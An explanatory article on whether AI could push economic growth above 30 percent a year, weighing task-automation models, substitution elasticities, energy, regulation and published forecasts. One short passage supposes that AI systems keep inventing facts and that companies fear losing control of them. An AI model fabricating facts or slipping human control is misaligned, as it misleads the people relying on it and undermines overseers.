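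Suppose people initially spend half their income on goods that AI makes and half on services that humans provide. Output of the goods grows by 30 percent a year, and output of the services grows by 1 percent. The two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. The economy's growth rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of spending.

| Year | Share of spending on AI-made goods | Growth of total output |
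|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 22% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 7% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

After 20 years, output of the AI-made goods has risen 190-fold, but they are so cheap that they hardly count in total growth.

### Steady growth and explosive growth

The slowdown in the table happens because AI never learns to provide the services. In a 2019 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what happens if machines keep taking over human tasks. Each time they take one over, the existing machines have to cover more tasks, while the workers can concentrate on fewer. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, and investment keeps the machines plentiful, output per person eventually grows at a steady rate:

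growth = x / (1 − σ)

With σ at 0.5, each halving of the human share of tasks lets output quadruple. Twice as many workers do each remaining task, which doubles output, and those tasks make up half as large a share of all tasks, which doubles it again. A halving every 70 years gives the 2 percent growth of Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. People do a shrinking share of the tasks but keep a stable share of income, so a long history of automation is compatible with steady growth.

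*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends the 2019 model. In this framework, growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

### How high is the ceiling?

If automation stops short of the last tasks, total output has a ceiling. Imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks, all done by people, where y is the quantity of each. When σ is 0.5, total output is

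Y = 100 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀₀)

At first every y is 1, so Y is 1. Then AI begins to do 90 of the 100 tasks in unlimited quantities, and their terms in the sum fall to zero. If the number of workers on the other ten tasks stays the same, the sum is 10 and Y is 100/10, a tenfold rise. If all the displaced workers join them and do the work equally well, each remaining y rises to 10 and Y is 100, the same hundredfold rise as in the earlier example of a temporary surge.

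At 30 percent growth, output rises tenfold in about nine years and a hundredfold in nearly 18. A limit on the level of output therefore does not rule out a decade of explosive growth. Davidson accepts that bottlenecks would eventually slow the economy, but thinks a boom could come first.

The next table repeats the example for other values of σ. The last column shows how many of the 100 tasks AI would have to take over to allow ten years of 30 percent annual growth, which would multiply output almost 14 times.

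| σ | Rise in output if workers stay | Rise if workers move | Tasks AI must take over for a ten-year boom, if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8-fold | 18-fold | 88 |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold | 84 |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 73 |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 48 |

If workers could not move between tasks, a ten-year boom would require AI to take over 93 percent of tasks when the elasticity σ is 0.5, and 99.8 percent when it is 0.3. Retraining and hiring could therefore matter as much as the elasticity. Assuming unlimited AI workers is also generous, since they need chips and robots.

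### What would unlimited software be worth?

Charles Jones has made the best-known recent argument that such limits will keep growth modest for decades. He calls the limiting tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

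With Christopher Tonetti, he calculates how much richer the economy would be if machines did some of today's work in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed. If that work now accounts for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Work that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
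| Cognitive work, if it is a third of the economy | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Cognitive work, if it is half | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and cognitive work's share at a third. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Charles Jones, in which replacing all cognitive labour, taken as half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same result with σ at 0.2. That gain would sustain growth of 30 percent a year for eight months.

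The formula leaves out what displaced workers do next. Suppose cognitive work is a third of the economy, physical work another third and capital the rest. If every office worker took a physical job and did it as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 50 percent instead of 19 percent. Few accountants could become good electricians quickly, so the actual gain would probably be between the two. The formula also omits research, and AI that could do all cognitive work could help design robots for the physical work, which would remove some of the weak links.

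### How much did past automation contribute?

To include research, Jones and Tonetti first estimate how automation has affected growth since 1950. Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that American businesses needed both in 1950 and today, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one. On average, the machines' share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines thus took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which halves the human share every 41 years.

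Over the same period, labour productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, machines taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year would by itself raise it by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. Everything else, including any improvement in how well people do their tasks, would then have contributed about −0.1 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, since a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950 was. They infer that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

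Most growth in total factor productivity (TFP) after 1950 came from using machines for more tasks. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at the same pace, at least 87 percent of that growth would not have happened.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate was half as high, the machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results. They also put the machines' lead at 5 points or more across the industries they studied, but cut it to about 3 in the March version.

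### When would growth accelerate?

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which research improves machines, machines take over more tasks in production and research, and higher output pays for more research. They run it with two sets of numbers.

If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually take over every task or leave 3 percent of them to people forever. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task, but if people keep some, it falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

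In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), from a talk in May, the highest labelled growth rate rises to 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 2040 as the year for that rate.

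The paper describes this as a notably slow explosion. But if income becomes infinite before 2060, growth has to pass 30 percent some time after 2040, decades before Davidson's deadline of 2100. The paper therefore gives much more reason to doubt a boom in the next ten years than one this century.

The model also has a simple test for whether growth eventually explodes even if people always keep a shrinking sliver of the tasks:

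(h + x / (1 − σ)) / g > 1

Here h is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the automation rate and g is the initial growth of total output. With h at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7 percent, g at 3 percent and σ at 0.3, the left side is about 0.98. For the computer industry, where x is about 4 percent, the left side is about 2.

Historical automation comes close to the threshold, and would reach it if x were 1.75 percent. A more exact calculation gives 0.95 for the historical case. At that value, growth climbs to 19 percent a year over a very long time but does not explode. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the historical case would pass the threshold too. In this model, weak links mainly delay fast growth rather than prevent it.

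### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found in their four-sector model that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The steady-growth formula shows roughly how fast automation must advance for 30 percent growth, assuming that investment can supply the machines.

| σ | How often the human share of tasks must halve | Compared with the US pace since 1950 |
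|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every 5.3 years | 8 times as fast |
| 0.3 | Every 3.8 years | 11 times as fast |
| 0.2 | Every 3.3 years | 12 times as fast |

Even the computer industry, where the human share has halved about every 17 years, falls far short of these speeds.

Bayesian Investor argues that the historical pace of automation is a poor guide because newer AI systems can apply what they learn in one task to others. Engineers had to design earlier machines for one job at a time, so the last jobs took longest to automate. A robot that could do general labour as well as a typical person could take over most of the remaining tasks at about the same time, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would stop mattering. The blog predicts such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Energy and other physical inputs would then limit growth.

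The prediction relies partly on METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. Those tasks are cognitive, so extending the trend to physical work is conjecture. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US military held a robot-car race in 2005. He also recalls Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

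Both examples are reasonable evidence that the last few tasks in a job can be hard to automate. But self-driving cars began as specialised systems, so their history is weaker evidence about what a general-purpose robot could do. The two sides could agree on the economics and still differ by decades over when such a robot will arrive.

Companies can also redesign work so that a machine does not have to copy a person. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by letting new procedures accomplish the same task. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, later used an ox and a plough, and now use tractors guided by satellite. Redesign can remove a bottleneck sooner than one would expect from comparing people and machines job by job, but the historical automation rate already includes past redesigns.

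Bayesian Investor adds that people could keep some tasks, such as dementia care and professional sport, without slowing the industries that build more machines. That may be true of mines, factories and power stations, but GDP weights each product by what people spend on it. If people spent most of their income on human care, slow growth in care would hold down GDP growth even while the number of robots doubled every year or two.

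In the data-driven model by Farboodi and colleagues, work on bottleneck tasks generates the data from which machines learn to do them. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the economy has to keep doing the ones that machines do badly, so it keeps producing these data. If tasks are easy to substitute, production can concentrate on what machines already do well, and they may never learn the rest. A low σ therefore slows growth at first but makes full automation more likely later. Full automation can still take a long time. If data from one group of tasks are of little use elsewhere, machines may take over that group quickly while people still do most of the work in the wider economy.

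### What if AI can do everything?

In a 2025 paper, Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work at some finite cost, and asks which work people would keep. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth cannot continue without, from supplementary work, which is not essential to growth. As computing power expands, the bottleneck work that people still do becomes scarcer and more valuable, until it is worth using computers to do it. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output grows in line with computing power. People may keep some supplementary work, but their wages approach the cost of the computing that could replace them, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

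The result assumes that AI will be able to do everything, which rules out any lasting human bottleneck, so it is not evidence against doubts about that assumption. Some work may also be valuable because a person does it. Trammell and Korinek mention Korinek's conjecture that people will remain in demand for child care, sport, the arts, religious services and the supervision of AI. They add that total spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen towards zero, even though motor vehicles and motorboats replaced them for most purposes.

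Such services would not necessarily hold growth far below 30 percent. If people always spent a fifth of their income on them, and the supply of everything else grew by 30 percent a year, total output would grow by about 23 percent a year even if the services did not grow at all. Growth would fade only if people spent a steadily larger share of their income on these services as other things became abundant, as in the first table. Nobody has evidence on how people would spend incomes ten or a hundred times as high as today's.

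### What do measured elasticities support?

Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are well below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues, who reviewed many studies and argue for an average of 0.3, as well as newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. These figures should overstate σ between tasks, because they include some switching of tasks from people to machines.

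Computers provide a more direct test. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers and related technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should be growing. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1.

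The elasticity of substitution between labour and AI may also fall as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision, which costs a lot to train for a new task but little to run, so large firms adopt it first. In its projection, 23 percent of firms, employing 60 percent of workers, use the technology by 2035. As automation proceeds, the elasticity drops from above 1 to below 1, meaning that AI replaces people easily at first but the remaining work is harder to do without them. The projection covers only one technology, but it suggests that rapid early automation might be a poor guide to what follows.

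The evidence therefore favours the sceptics for as long as people must do a substantial share of essential tasks, probably for the next decade and perhaps for two or more. Several models of explosive growth already set σ below 1 (Korinek and Suh use 0.5 and GATE about 0.61), so the evidence damages these models less than it may seem to. Lowering those values to 0.2 or 0.3 would delay a boom and shrink any boom before full automation.

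The estimates are much less informative over a longer period. Economists measured them when machines could do only some human tasks, so they show how well those machines replaced workers. A machine that could do every task at a competitive cost would be a perfect substitute for a worker, however low the elasticity between tasks. Whether growth could reach 30 percent later this century depends more on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks, which the elasticities do not measure.

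## Which physical, legal and social limits could keep growth below 30 percent?

Machines that could do every task would still need energy, materials and time, and people would have to permit their use. Most growth equations leave these limits out. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth and estimate how likely each is to prevent it, assuming AI can broadly replace human labour.

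| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Scarce land, energy or other inputs | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | 10–33% |
| AI that does not reliably do what people want | 10–33% |
| Errors in measuring GDP | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | 1–10% |
| Preference for human services | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
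| Physical limits, such as the speed of light | 1–10% |

If the nine obstacles were independent, the chance that none of them applied would be between 9 and 57 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100, given such AI, at about even (33 to 66 percent on their scale), and they consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. One reason for their estimate is that they expect the obstacles to be correlated, because AI that was very good at solving problems would help people overcome most of them. They have since founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they now have a commercial interest in the question. The Dwarkesh Podcast describes them as convinced that explosive growth will come.

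### Energy and materials

The Earth has room for a much larger economy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. Towns and cities cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if they had to expand in proportion to output, output could grow about 67-fold before using all of that land, which would take 16 years at 30 percent growth.

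Expanding the energy supply quickly is a harder problem. If a solar panel takes 100 units of energy to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than they can power the production of more panels. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates that a solar power sector built with current technology would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital. Steelworks and machine-tool factories take a month or less.

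Fossil fuels would allow faster growth for a while. But the first part of the series estimates that building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the world's oil, and that burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The next table shows how fast a fully automated economy could grow on different energy sources. It assumes factories are staffed around the clock and ignores construction delays. The last column comes from a saving rule that reproduces Binder's other estimates.

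| Energy source | Growth if people reinvest everything | Growth if people also consume |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 120% | 58% |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 79% | 38% |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 65% | 31% |
| Solar with batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 57% | 26% |

With ordinary consumption, solar power would thus keep growth below 30 percent. Binder's range of 38 to 77 percent is higher partly because he accounts for depletion and the switch to clean energy only by doubling mining and fossil-fuel costs. If factories ran no more hours than they do today, his estimate would be 26 percent.

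Better technology could remove this limit. Binder sketches a lightweight solar power system whose parts last one year instead of 25. The system, including storage, long-distance transmission and the factories that make it, could double in about two weeks. It depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder warns that complex products such as robots and chips might then become the slowest part of the economy.

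An energy system six times as large as today's world supply would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs could probably do without caesium. A system about 55 times as large would use 90 percent of known copper reserves, but reaching that size would take 15 years at 30 percent growth a year. Energy therefore seems most likely to limit growth early on, before engineers have improved on today's equipment.

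### Time to build and time to test

Construction and delivery delays slow growth because new capital produces nothing until it is in use. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and some specialised machines take more than a year to arrive. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of such delays, an economy that would otherwise grow by 50 percent a year grows by 31 percent if investment takes two years on average to come into use. One that would otherwise grow by 30 percent grows by 21 percent.

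If people reinvested everything, Binder's fossil-fuelled economy would still grow by 58 percent a year with average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment. With ordinary consumption, growth would fall to about 27 percent.

It would also take time to build up an automated sector from almost nothing. In the second part of the series, people divert a share of GDP to this sector, which also reinvests everything it produces. If the sector can grow by 80 percent a year and capital is worth 3.5 years of output, as in the United States, total output first doubles after about four years with a 20 percent share, five years with 10 percent and eight years with 2 percent. Investing less therefore delays the boom but does not change how fast the sector eventually grows. Binder's growth rates are consistent with earlier work on an "industrial explosion" by Davidson and Rose Hadshar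 of Forethought.

Experiments may be harder to speed up than construction. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate in *Asterisk* magazine, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how much AI could speed them up. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, points out that crops take time to grow, diseases take time to progress, and researchers usually need the result of one test to plan the next. Besiroglu replies that a richer world could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, make experiments more informative, and replace some with simulations.

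Suppose a product takes ten years to develop, including six years of tests. Unlimited thinking would cut development to six years at best. If running tests in parallel also gave the same information in two years, development would be five times as fast as before. Clancy considers such savings speculative, and nobody has measured how large they could be across the economy.

This limit applies mainly to growth from new technology, which Binder's estimates leave out. He calculates that physical output would have to grow more than tenfold to give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American, which would take at least nine years at 30 percent a year.

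### Laws and politics

Governments could restrict large training runs, require human professionals in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep data from AI developers. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to delay growth but doubt that they would last for decades, partly because training becomes cheaper. In the debate, Besiroglu says the cost falls by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, so a government trying to prevent it would have to monitor almost everyone.

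Governments may not be able to rely on limits to AI training if training becomes cheap. But explosive growth also requires enormous numbers of chips, robots and factories, which governments could easily find.

Erdil and Besiroglu also cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports. Smugglers still took out workers, machines and blueprints, and the government eventually gave up. The case shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from other countries. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people oppose a technology in their own country, since England was eager to use its machines.

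Many of the laws that could slow growth already exist. Clancy lists planning permission, environmental reviews, drug trials, and licences for lawyers, accountants and plumbers. He expects governments to adapt these rules to advanced AI, but slowly. Besiroglu answers that the potential gains would create strong pressure for change, and that people who profit from AI might gain political power as workers lose it. Clancy points out that this assumes AI has already become very powerful despite the bottlenecks.

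Davidson responds to the objection about political resistance by arguing that a single country allowing full automation would outgrow the rest. How quickly this would raise world growth depends on that country's starting size. Suppose it grows by 40 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. World growth passes 30 percent once the country produces about 73 percent of world output, which takes about seven years if it starts with a quarter of the world economy, but 18 years if it starts with 1 percent. Meanwhile, it would need materials, equipment and security from attack. Regulation could therefore delay a boom by a decade or two, even if it could not stop growth permanently.

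### Slow adoption

Companies may take years to make use of AI that already works. Besiroglu notes that earlier machines automated small parts of production and required many costly changes at once. He expects that AI able to do everything a person can would fit into existing work more easily. Binder likewise compares its arrival to an influx of skilled workers, and adds that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Clancy replies that companies have always had strong reasons to automate expensive work and have spent more and more on research, yet growth has not risen.

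If the eventual gain from full automation were large enough, only very slow adoption could prevent a boom. Suppose full automation made the world economy 10,000 times as large. Spread evenly over 80 years, that gain would amount to growth of 12 percent a year. For growth to average at least 30 percent, the gain would have to arrive within 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years, so on this assumption average growth could be above or below 30 percent.

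They argue that most of the growth would in any case come near the end of automation, because the last human tasks hold back all the others. If AI took over 2 percent of today's tasks each year, σ were 0.5 and displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, growth would start at about 4 percent. It would pass 30 percent after about 42 years, when people still did 16 percent of the tasks. This late surge might never come if the last tasks took much longer to automate than the first.

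### Human service and unreliable AI

Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on human work, such as therapy and teaching, for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. With σ at about 0.7, output could still rise at least 3,000-fold if everything else became unlimited. If the share were 25 percent and σ were one third, output could rise at most eightfold. That would count as explosive growth only if it took less than eight years.

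Failures of AI safety could have a similar effect. If AI systems continued to invent facts, people would have to check their work. If companies feared losing control of them, they might give them less independence and leave important decisions to people. Erdil and Besiroglu say that if these problems left 25 percent of tasks to people, with σ at one third, they could well prevent explosive growth. Yet they consider explosive growth possible under the same eightfold limit when the cause is a preference for human service. The difference must be how quickly the gain would arrive, which they do not estimate.

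Developers might also hold back an AI system, even without an international agreement, if it were too unsafe to use profitably. Fear of a catastrophe could reduce investment too, since people save less if they doubt they will live to enjoy the returns. Under the saving rule used for the energy table, each additional 10 percentage points of annual catastrophe risk lowers growth by nearly 7 points.

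### "A billion little bottlenecks"

Clancy doubts that any one of these limits would be enough to keep growth below 30 percent. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", with materials scarce in one industry, training data in another and permits in a third. More intelligence might achieve nothing in some activities, such as advertising contests between rival brands or lawsuits over patents. Industries without obstacles could grow explosively, but cost disease would shrink their share of GDP.

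In the debate, Clancy gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI able to do most or all human tasks would raise growth at least tenfold for at least a decade. Besiroglu gives 65 percent and considers anything from 25 to 75 percent reasonable. He argues that a resource can hold back the economy only if it is vital, hard to replace and hard to increase tenfold. That test is sensible for a single resource, but it doesn't cover the combined effect of many small delays, which Clancy raises.

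A central disagreement is whether overcoming one bottleneck would make people more likely to overcome the others. It would if AI is a general problem-solver, but it would help little if each bottleneck depends on local facts, such as how long a particular trial takes or who can veto a power line. Clancy also distrusts growth models when they are applied so far outside the conditions economists built them to explain. His doubts justify wide uncertainty but not any particular growth rate, because he does not estimate how much the small delays would add up to.

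Davidson's replies to the same worry vary in strength. He is right that the incentive to remove bottlenecks would be enormous. China's catch-up growth, which he also cites, shows that a large economy can at least build factories and cities quickly. His example of companies that grow by 30 percent a year is weak evidence, because a company can hire workers and buy supplies from the rest of the economy, and the world as a whole cannot. Bacteria can double every ten minutes, but only in ideal conditions, and they don't need roads, permits or chip factories to grow. They show that physics allows complex systems to grow quickly, which few sceptics deny.

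### Could GDP miss the boom?

Because of cost disease, even a dramatic increase in one service's output can add little to GDP. Suppose a service starts at 1 percent of total spending, and AI doubles its output every year while its price falls by 75 percent, so that spending on it halves each year. After ten years, the service's output has risen about a thousandfold but has added only about 2 percent to GDP in total.

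The service's shrinking weight in GDP may be correct. In a simple model of consumer demand, Erdil and Besiroglu show that GDP rises exactly in line with what people gain from consumption. The service loses weight because people already have plenty of it and place little value on having more.

GDP misses gains from products that have no price. If a free AI adviser replaces a $200 consultation, the patient can spend the $200 on something else. GDP counts that purchase but leaves out the free advice. Statistical agencies can also be slow to include new products, and may miss part of the benefit when they do.

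The known gaps in measured growth are small so far. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014, when growth averaged 2.5 percent. Other estimates for free digital services are in the tenths of a point. The gap would have to be many times larger to hide growth of 30 percent. Free AI doctors, teachers and lawyers might be worth far more than free web pages, but nobody has measured their value.

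Erdil and Besiroglu also find it reassuring that early GDP estimates do not differ systematically from later, more complete ones, but that comparison cannot reveal gains that both sets of estimates leave out. Erdil and Besiroglu expect statistical agencies to adapt to faster change, and they care more about what AI does to the physical world than about GDP. Energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively while official GDP growth stayed well below 30 percent.

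## Why do some technologists and economists project a boom and others a fraction of a point?

Published estimates of what AI will add to yearly growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point to about 30 points. The lowest come from economists who add up the savings on tasks that AI can already help with. The highest come mostly from people in the AI industry, who assume much more capable AI. Some of the best-known high figures are scenarios or goals, although people often repeat them as forecasts.

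### What the optimists claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest claims in June 2024. He wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that growth could reach 30 percent a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". He expected AI to match the best AI researchers by about 2027. Companies could then run about 100 million copies of it, which would make a decade of progress in AI software within a year. The resulting systems would solve robotics, robots would run the factories, and research in every field would speed up.

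Aschenbrenner says that the growth rate follows fairly directly from economists' models, but he does not calculate it. He accepts that regulation, public resistance and a preference for human nannies would slow GDP growth, and that robots might cause a few years of delay. Binder's estimates reach two doublings in a year, or 300 percent growth, only if an economy reinvests everything it produces and also changes its production methods.

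The first part of the timetable can already be tested. In his slower version, AI speeds up AI research 1.5- to 2-fold in 2026 or 2027 and tenfold by 2028 or 2029. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026 is consistent with the first step, but it provides no evidence about the robots and factories on which the growth figure depends.

AI for Less Suffering quotes Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which calls 20 percent annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario" and perhaps a goal to aim for. That rate would be twice China's average during its boom. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* reports that Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, treats sustained growth of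 10 to 20 percent as plausible once AI greatly accelerates science.

Elon Musk's projection is much lower and for a much earlier date. In September 2026, according to The Tribune, he guessed that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, from 2 percent to 4 percent, "maybe even more", but he gave no calculation. The US economy grew by more than 4 percent in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom.

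In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Financial Express notes that the figure comes from the most extreme of three scenarios by Anthropic's economists and is not a prediction. Clark said reaching it depended on AI spreading through the economy in the coming year. A month earlier, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, he had told NPR that he expected AI to spread more slowly than people think.

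| Who and when | Figure | Area | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 30% a year or more | World | Forecast of what could follow superhuman AI |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 20% a year | Developing countries | Goal |
| Amodei, January 2026 | 10–20% a year | Unspecified | Possibility |
| Musk, September 2026 | About 4% in 2027 | United States | Forecast |
| Clark, October 2026 | $44 trillion by 2030 | United States | Scenario |

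Vaguer claims are easy to exaggerate. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites a post by Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and interprets this as growth of 100 percent a year. But Douglas didn't say how many doublings to expect, and two in a decade would require growth of only about 15 percent a year.

### Tasks, adoption and savings

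Economists who study AI's effect on existing work mostly use one piece of arithmetic. A cheaper way of doing a task helps the economy in proportion to what people spend on that task. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all costs and becomes 30 percent cheaper, the economy saves 0.3 percent. Adding up the savings gives the rise in total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of costs × share of work AI can do × share of that work done with AI × saving per task

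Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, used this method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of US work, and that companies could profitably use it for 23 percent of that work within ten years. Trials of early AI tools suggested an average saving of 27 percent in labour costs, and labour made up about 57 percent of total costs. The gain is therefore

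0.57 × 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.007

That is 0.7 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. A revised version puts the total at 0.66 percent.

The arithmetic is hard to fault for small changes, but each input is debatable. The 23 percent, for example, comes from a study of computer vision, which companies often have to adapt to each task at considerable cost, whereas a general-purpose language model needs much less adapting. If companies used AI for all the work it could affect, with the other inputs unchanged, the gain would be 3 percent over the decade, or 0.3 percentage points a year.

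Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other readings of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and got 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. When they assumed that AI would match the earlier waves of electrification and computing, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in 2024, mainly because they expected AI to reach more tasks and spread further than Acemoglu did. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in September 2025 that AI would raise US GDP by a total of 1.5 percent by 2035.

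Some economists expect a gain that is large by historical standards but far from explosive. In a 2023 essay, *Machines of Mind*, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive over a decade or two. Since such work accounts for about 60 percent of the value of output, total output would rise by 0.6 × 30, or 18 percent. They thought faster innovation could add to this. Also in 2023, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI could add about 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth.

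| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton | GDP | About 0.15 points |
| OECD | TFP | 0.25–0.6 points |
| Aghion and Bunel, Acemoglu's formula | Productivity | 0.07–1.24 points |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Output | 0.8–1.7 points |
| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity | About 1.5 points |

The estimates in the table use different measures, but converting them all to GDP would still leave them below the technologists' projections. Even at the highest estimate, US growth would rise only from about 2 percent to 3.7 percent.

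### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, fit most of this range into one model of the US economy up to 2030. Before collaborating on it, Korinek had modelled growth of 18 percent after full automation, while Charles Jones had argued that weak links would keep growth modest for decades. A user can represent either view by changing a few of the model's inputs.

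The scenarios all start from the same estimate for mid-2026. At that point, AI could do tasks that made up 14 percent of the country's work, measured by wages, and people used it about 10 percent of the time they did those tasks, so AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work. The 14 percent figure comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and the 10 percent figure draws on a government survey of businesses.

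The inputs are logarithmic gains of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 by 2030, which mean that the cost of a task falls by 26, 36 and 55 percent respectively.

| Input | Acemoglu, over ten years | Modest, by 2030 | Substantial, by 2030 | Extreme, by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can do | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of that work done with AI | 0.23 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task | 27% lower labour cost | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
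| Resulting rise in TFP | 0.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The modest scenario is nearly the same as Acemoglu's calculation, except that the gain arrives sooner. Each input in the extreme scenario is at most three times as large as in the modest one, but the inputs are multiplied together, so the productivity gain is about 20 times as large. People who disagree moderately about each input can therefore arrive at very different growth forecasts.

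| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
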